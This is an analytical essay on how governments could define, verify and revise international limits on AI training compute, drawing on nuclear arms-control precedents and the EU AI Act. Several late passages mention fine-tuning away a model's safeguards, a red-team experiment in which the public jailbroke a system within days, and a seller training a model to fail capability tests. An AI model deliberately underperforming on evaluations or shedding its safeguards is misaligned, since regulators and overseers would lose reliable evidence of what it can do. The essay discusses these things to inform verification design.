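Even a small chance of a false accusation on each run adds up. If each country carries out ten training runs a year at exactly 10^25, the chance of at least one false accusation that year is 40 per cent, which is nearly enough to make the deal collapse in the repeated game with false alarms. Countries could cut that chance to about 9 per cent by using slightly less compute, 8 × 10^24, for each run.

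A government can also look at many runs together. Suppose it takes the geometric mean of its estimates for ten runs and objects if the result exceeds 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching a rival that always trains with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only about a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing one that stays at the cap. But this works only if the errors are independent, without a shared bias like the one in American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

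The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, also had a grey band. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington and Moscow recognised that their scientists couldn't predict yields exactly, and agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not be a violation. Either side could ask for consultations about such a breach. The understanding didn't define "slight", and it didn't stop the Reagan administration from accusing the Soviet Union of violations, because American estimates of some Soviet tests were well above 150 kilotons.

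Negotiators can also put the band below the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This allows no training above the limit, but it means monitoring many more people. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s can do 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and many universities and small companies own that many.

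### Consultation and closer inspection

A query is useful only if it leads to better information. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe what a government could do after an unclear finding, starting with the mildest response:

- Ask for clarification, ideally through a consultative commission.
- Investigate the suspicious site or organisation more closely, for example by checking more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff.
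- Use methods that the agreement normally rules out, such as letting people read the developer's declarations or code instead of relying on a program that answers only yes or no.
- Demand that some or all of the country's AI clusters shut down during the investigation.
- Impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a rival can't build up a large violation from many doubtful ones.

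The International Atomic Energy Agency does something like the second step. When it can't account for material at a nuclear plant, it may have the plant take a complete new inventory. Baker and colleagues point out that the inspected side also has a reason to keep good records, because a closer investigation takes up its time and money.

Closer inspection could make false accusations under the 10^25 limit much rarer and catch more violations. Suppose that after a query inspectors can see the developer's logs, which give estimates within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 95 per cent of the time, and that the governments declare a violation only if the first estimate exceeds 1.5 × 10^25 and the second exceeds 1.3 × 10^25. The chance of a false accusation for a run at the cap falls from 2.5 to 0.3 per cent, and the chance of catching a run of 1.5 × 10^25 rises from 21 to 43 per cent. With twenty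 runs a year at the cap, the yearly chance of at least one false accusation falls from 40 per cent to about 6.

This assumes that the logs are genuine, that the two errors are unrelated, and that the developer's government lets the inspectors in. Twenty runs at the cap would lead to two or three queries a year even if everybody complied. A government might also raise queries just to learn something useful about a rival's AI industry. The agreement could limit closer inspections to, say, four a year on each side, but a cheater might then wait until its rival had used up its inspections.

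Shutting down clusters with a total of 100,000 chips for 30 days costs $144 million if an hour of a chip's time is worth $2. Baker and colleagues reserve shutdowns for extreme cases.

Consultation also has to be fast. The Standing Consultative Commission normally met twice a year, and a 100-day training run could begin and end between two of its sessions. A commission for AI would need permanent staff, a deadline for answering queries, and a rule for what happens if the deadline is missed. For example, if a query left unanswered for 14 days automatically led to an inspection, a government would gain much less by stalling. It could still refuse to let inspectors into a data centre, and the other side would then have to decide how to respond.

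### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a set of conditions that guarantees compliance for anyone who meets them. Other conduct may still be allowed, but it has to satisfy a vaguer test. Two governments that had promised to avoid "destabilising" military clusters might agree that a cluster of under 20,000 chips, open to inspection, is never destabilising. They would then need to argue only about clusters that were larger or closed to inspection.

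European regulators use a similar approach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate systemic risks", which could mean many things. A developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Anthropic signed, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

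The EU also has a numerical test for companies that modify somebody else's model. A company takes on the legal duties of a developer if it significantly changes the model's abilities, generality or risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model like DeepSeek's V3, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that stays well below this can be fairly confident that it has no new duties.

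But a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards or make it much better at a particular task, so the one-third test may protect some of the modifications that matter most. Governments may also do exactly what the safe harbour requires but neglect the promise behind it, as authoritarian states seem to have done with the firmly worded safeguards in the Paris Principles. A safe harbour must also reliably protect those who meet its terms. The American threshold of 12 million TPP looks like a safe harbour for exporters, but BIS reads its 2023 wording to cover some smaller sites too.

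### Definitions that only the governments know

Two governments can agree on a definition without publishing it. If they published the threshold, other countries and the two governments' own developers would know how far they could go. Publishing it might also reveal how well each government can monitor the other.

The understanding about slight breaches of the 150-kiloton limit was private at first. American and Soviet officials discussed it in 1974 and 1976. A document published by the Office of the Historian shows that Washington instructed its ambassador to confirm with Moscow what American officials would tell the Senate, so both sides knew that the understanding would become public.

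A secret definition can cause political trouble at home. In 1974 Senator Henry Jackson accused Henry Kissinger of using an unpublished clarification of SALT I to let Moscow have more submarine missiles than the agreement allowed. Kissinger replied that the clarification closed a loophole. Senators hadn't seen the text, so they couldn't easily judge who was right. A secret definition may also be forgotten or disowned when the officials who negotiated it leave.

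It suits AI less well than nuclear weapons for another reason. Governments build and test their own warheads, but private companies train most AI models and export most chips, and those companies can't obey a limit they haven't seen. The governments could publish the 10^25 limit and keep only the edges of the grey band secret. Companies would then stay closer to 10^25, since they wouldn't know that they would be accused only at twice that amount. But the other government would know, and could tell its own developers.

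### A number that somebody can revise

The EU AI Act combines a standard with a numerical threshold that the European Commission can revise. The Act applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. To make the standard easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks but may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

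The European Commission can revise the number but hasn't kept it up to date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one, although an internal note had listed a review among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Amendments to the Act in July left the duties on general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Since August the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Companies therefore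 have more reason to lobby over any change to the number.

How quickly a fixed number goes stale depends on how fast training methods improve. At threefold a year, a developer needs only a ninth of the compute for the same work two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at between two- and sixfold a year. The spread matters a great deal over several years. Two governments that agreed on 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and wanted to hold capability at that level would have to reduce the limit as follows:

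| Improvement per year | Share of the original compute needed after two years | Limit in 2028 (FLOP) | Limit in 2031 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1/4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 1/9 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | 1/36 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

By the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100s could do 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in less than a day, and nobody could enforce a limit that low. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. This restriction would slow the limit's decay, but it would be much harder to check than a restriction on chips.

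Researchers can't yet give a much narrower estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a fairly direct method, looking for models that match an earlier model's ability with less compute than any before them, but it found too few suitable models to tell whether the rate depends on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that it does, and that progress comes in jumps. By its measurements, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. At very small scales, the total gain was only about eightfold.

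This is a problem for an automatic schedule. Suppose the limit falls to a third of its value each year unless the governments decide otherwise. If methods improve only twofold a year, then after two years the limit allows less than half the capability that the governments meant to permit. If they improve sixfold a year, it allows capability that would originally have taken four times the permitted compute. A sudden jump in methods could make the limit far too loose within months. An automatic reduction is probably still better than a number that changes only by agreement, because a government that likes the limit getting looser could refuse to discuss it.

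Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry less about this decay. They argue that better methods also help whoever has the most compute, so the largest developers will stay ahead and can use their more capable models to defend against the rest. An agreement would then only need to govern the most advanced models at any given time, with thresholds that governments keep renegotiating, up or down. The argument is reasonable for an agreement that sets safety rules for leading developers and lets them keep growing. It is weaker for a cap, which holds back those same developers. Anyone cheating with a hidden cluster would gain from better methods while the defenders stayed below the limit.

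The body that revises a compute limit has to know the limit's purpose, because that determines whether the number should rise or fall. The EU's threshold identifies models near the frontier, and the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the Commission has a reason to raise it. A cap meant to hold capability steady has to fall over time, because more efficient training methods get more capability from the same compute.

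### Expiry and exit

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asked how an agreement to limit training compute should end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for a government that wants to leave early. New START required three months' notice, the ABM Treaty six months and the Washington Naval Treaty two years. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a government must wait twelve months to leave, or longer if it is at war when that period ends.

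He compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it can arrive whether or not the danger has passed, and developers can prepare for it. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, since the limit itself may have prevented them. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research would be the most relevant condition, but experts don't agree on how to measure it.

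Finke would therefore let the governments postpone the question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This resembles the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research first and agreed on cuts later, except that the AI limit would apply from the start.

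A government could also withdraw because of "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far also took about four months. The notice period is shorter than those in nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Governments have often disagreed about such clauses, and many still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

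Finke treats relaxation as something governments decide to do. But if methods improve threefold a year, a limit left unchanged for five years will allow models that would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. His proposal needs a limit that falls over time, or the agreement will have loosened in practice long before the organisation reports.

The default at the end of the five years also affects the bargaining, because the government that prefers it can wait. If the agreement lapses when the governments disagree, that is the government keener to resume training, and if it continues, it is the one that gains more from the limit. Lapsing was common in past treaties, and New START ended that way. A short automatic extension, perhaps of six months, would at least stop either side from using the approaching deadline as a threat.

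### Limits on what a model can do

Compute is only a stand-in for what governments actually worry about, which is what models can do. They could instead restrict exports of any model "capable of" carrying out a serious cyberattack. The difficulty is much like the one over the M-11, because what a model can do depends on what somebody adds to it. "Capable" might mean that:

- the model does it when an ordinary user asks;
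- the model does it with its safeguards switched off and with good tools, such as a program that lets it run code and try again;
- the model could do it after further training by the buyer;
- the model lets a beginner do it who otherwise couldn't.

The right meaning depends on what is being exported. A company that exports a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, loses control of the model. The buyer can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and copy it for others, so a limit on weights should be written on the assumption that the buyer will do all of this. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided the question by using a compute threshold. It would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, unless the weights were already public.

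Access is different because the model stays on the seller's computers. The seller can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts, so it is reasonable to judge access with the safeguards on and to make the limit depend partly on who the customer is. Anthropic has restricted access to Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected partners, as the second Mondaq article notes. But customers can train a smaller model on the answers they receive, which is called distillation. European regulators partly deal with this by counting the original model's compute too, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

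To apply any of these meanings, governments would need a test with a fixed set of tasks, tools, attempts and time, and each of these choices changes the result. A model that succeeds at a task in 5 per cent of attempts looks fairly harmless, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The number of tasks matters too. Suppose a model needs a licence if it completes at least half of 40 hacking tasks. A model whose true success rate is 45 per cent would reach that threshold by luck about three times in ten. With 400 tasks, it would reach it about one time in forty.

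The results of safeguard tests depend just as much on the testers' effort. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government relying on the first test could honestly certify the system as safe, then learn within a week of public testing that it was unsafe.

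The tests also become outdated quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI can complete software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and that length doubles about every seven months. More recent measurements suggest it doubles about every four months. If the hardest tasks in a test are eight times as long as current models can manage, models will complete them after three doublings, which take 21 months at the slower rate and a year at the faster one. Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model may do better after export because somebody has written better tools for it. A seller might also train a model to fail the test.

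So a treaty should leave out the test itself. It could name the dangerous activity, such as disabling a power grid, and let a technical body replace the test's tasks every six months. Finke thinks capability limits might eventually work without a stand-in like compute, but nobody has yet specified capability levels that a determined opponent couldn't get around. Until then, governments could use compute to decide which models to test, and the results to decide which need a licence.

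### What inspectors could check now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that governments could start using simple verification methods straight away if they let inspectors in. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Most of the more advanced methods needed years of research.

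Baker and colleagues reached a similar view a year later. They describe six largely separate ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Three rely on people: whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. These could give some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. The other three are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could probably get around all three until researchers do much more work on them.

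Baker and colleagues think that counting chip-hours, or the operations in a declared run, needs no major research. At 40 per cent of top speed, a site with fewer than 800 H100s can't reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. Inspectors could clear such a site by counting its chips, without learning what the owner uses them for. Owners of larger sites would have to show how their chips had been used.

Counting a site's chips is enough to check the limit only if the site works alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions but not for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could check this without reading any code. The restriction would also give "linked" a measurable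 meaning, though it would gradually become less effective as training methods came to need less communication.

Verifying model tests is harder. Inspectors have to know that they are testing the model the company really uses, and neither side wants to reveal its secrets. Chips that run only software both sides have approved could help, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a major government.

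A low limit is also hard to enforce in a country with many AI chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a small share of a country's AI compute could disappear within the margin of error. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of a country's 2 million H100s, the other 20,000 could carry out a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 15 days. A 10^27 FLOP run would take those chips four years, so inspectors could enforce that limit much more easily, but it would allow far more capable models.
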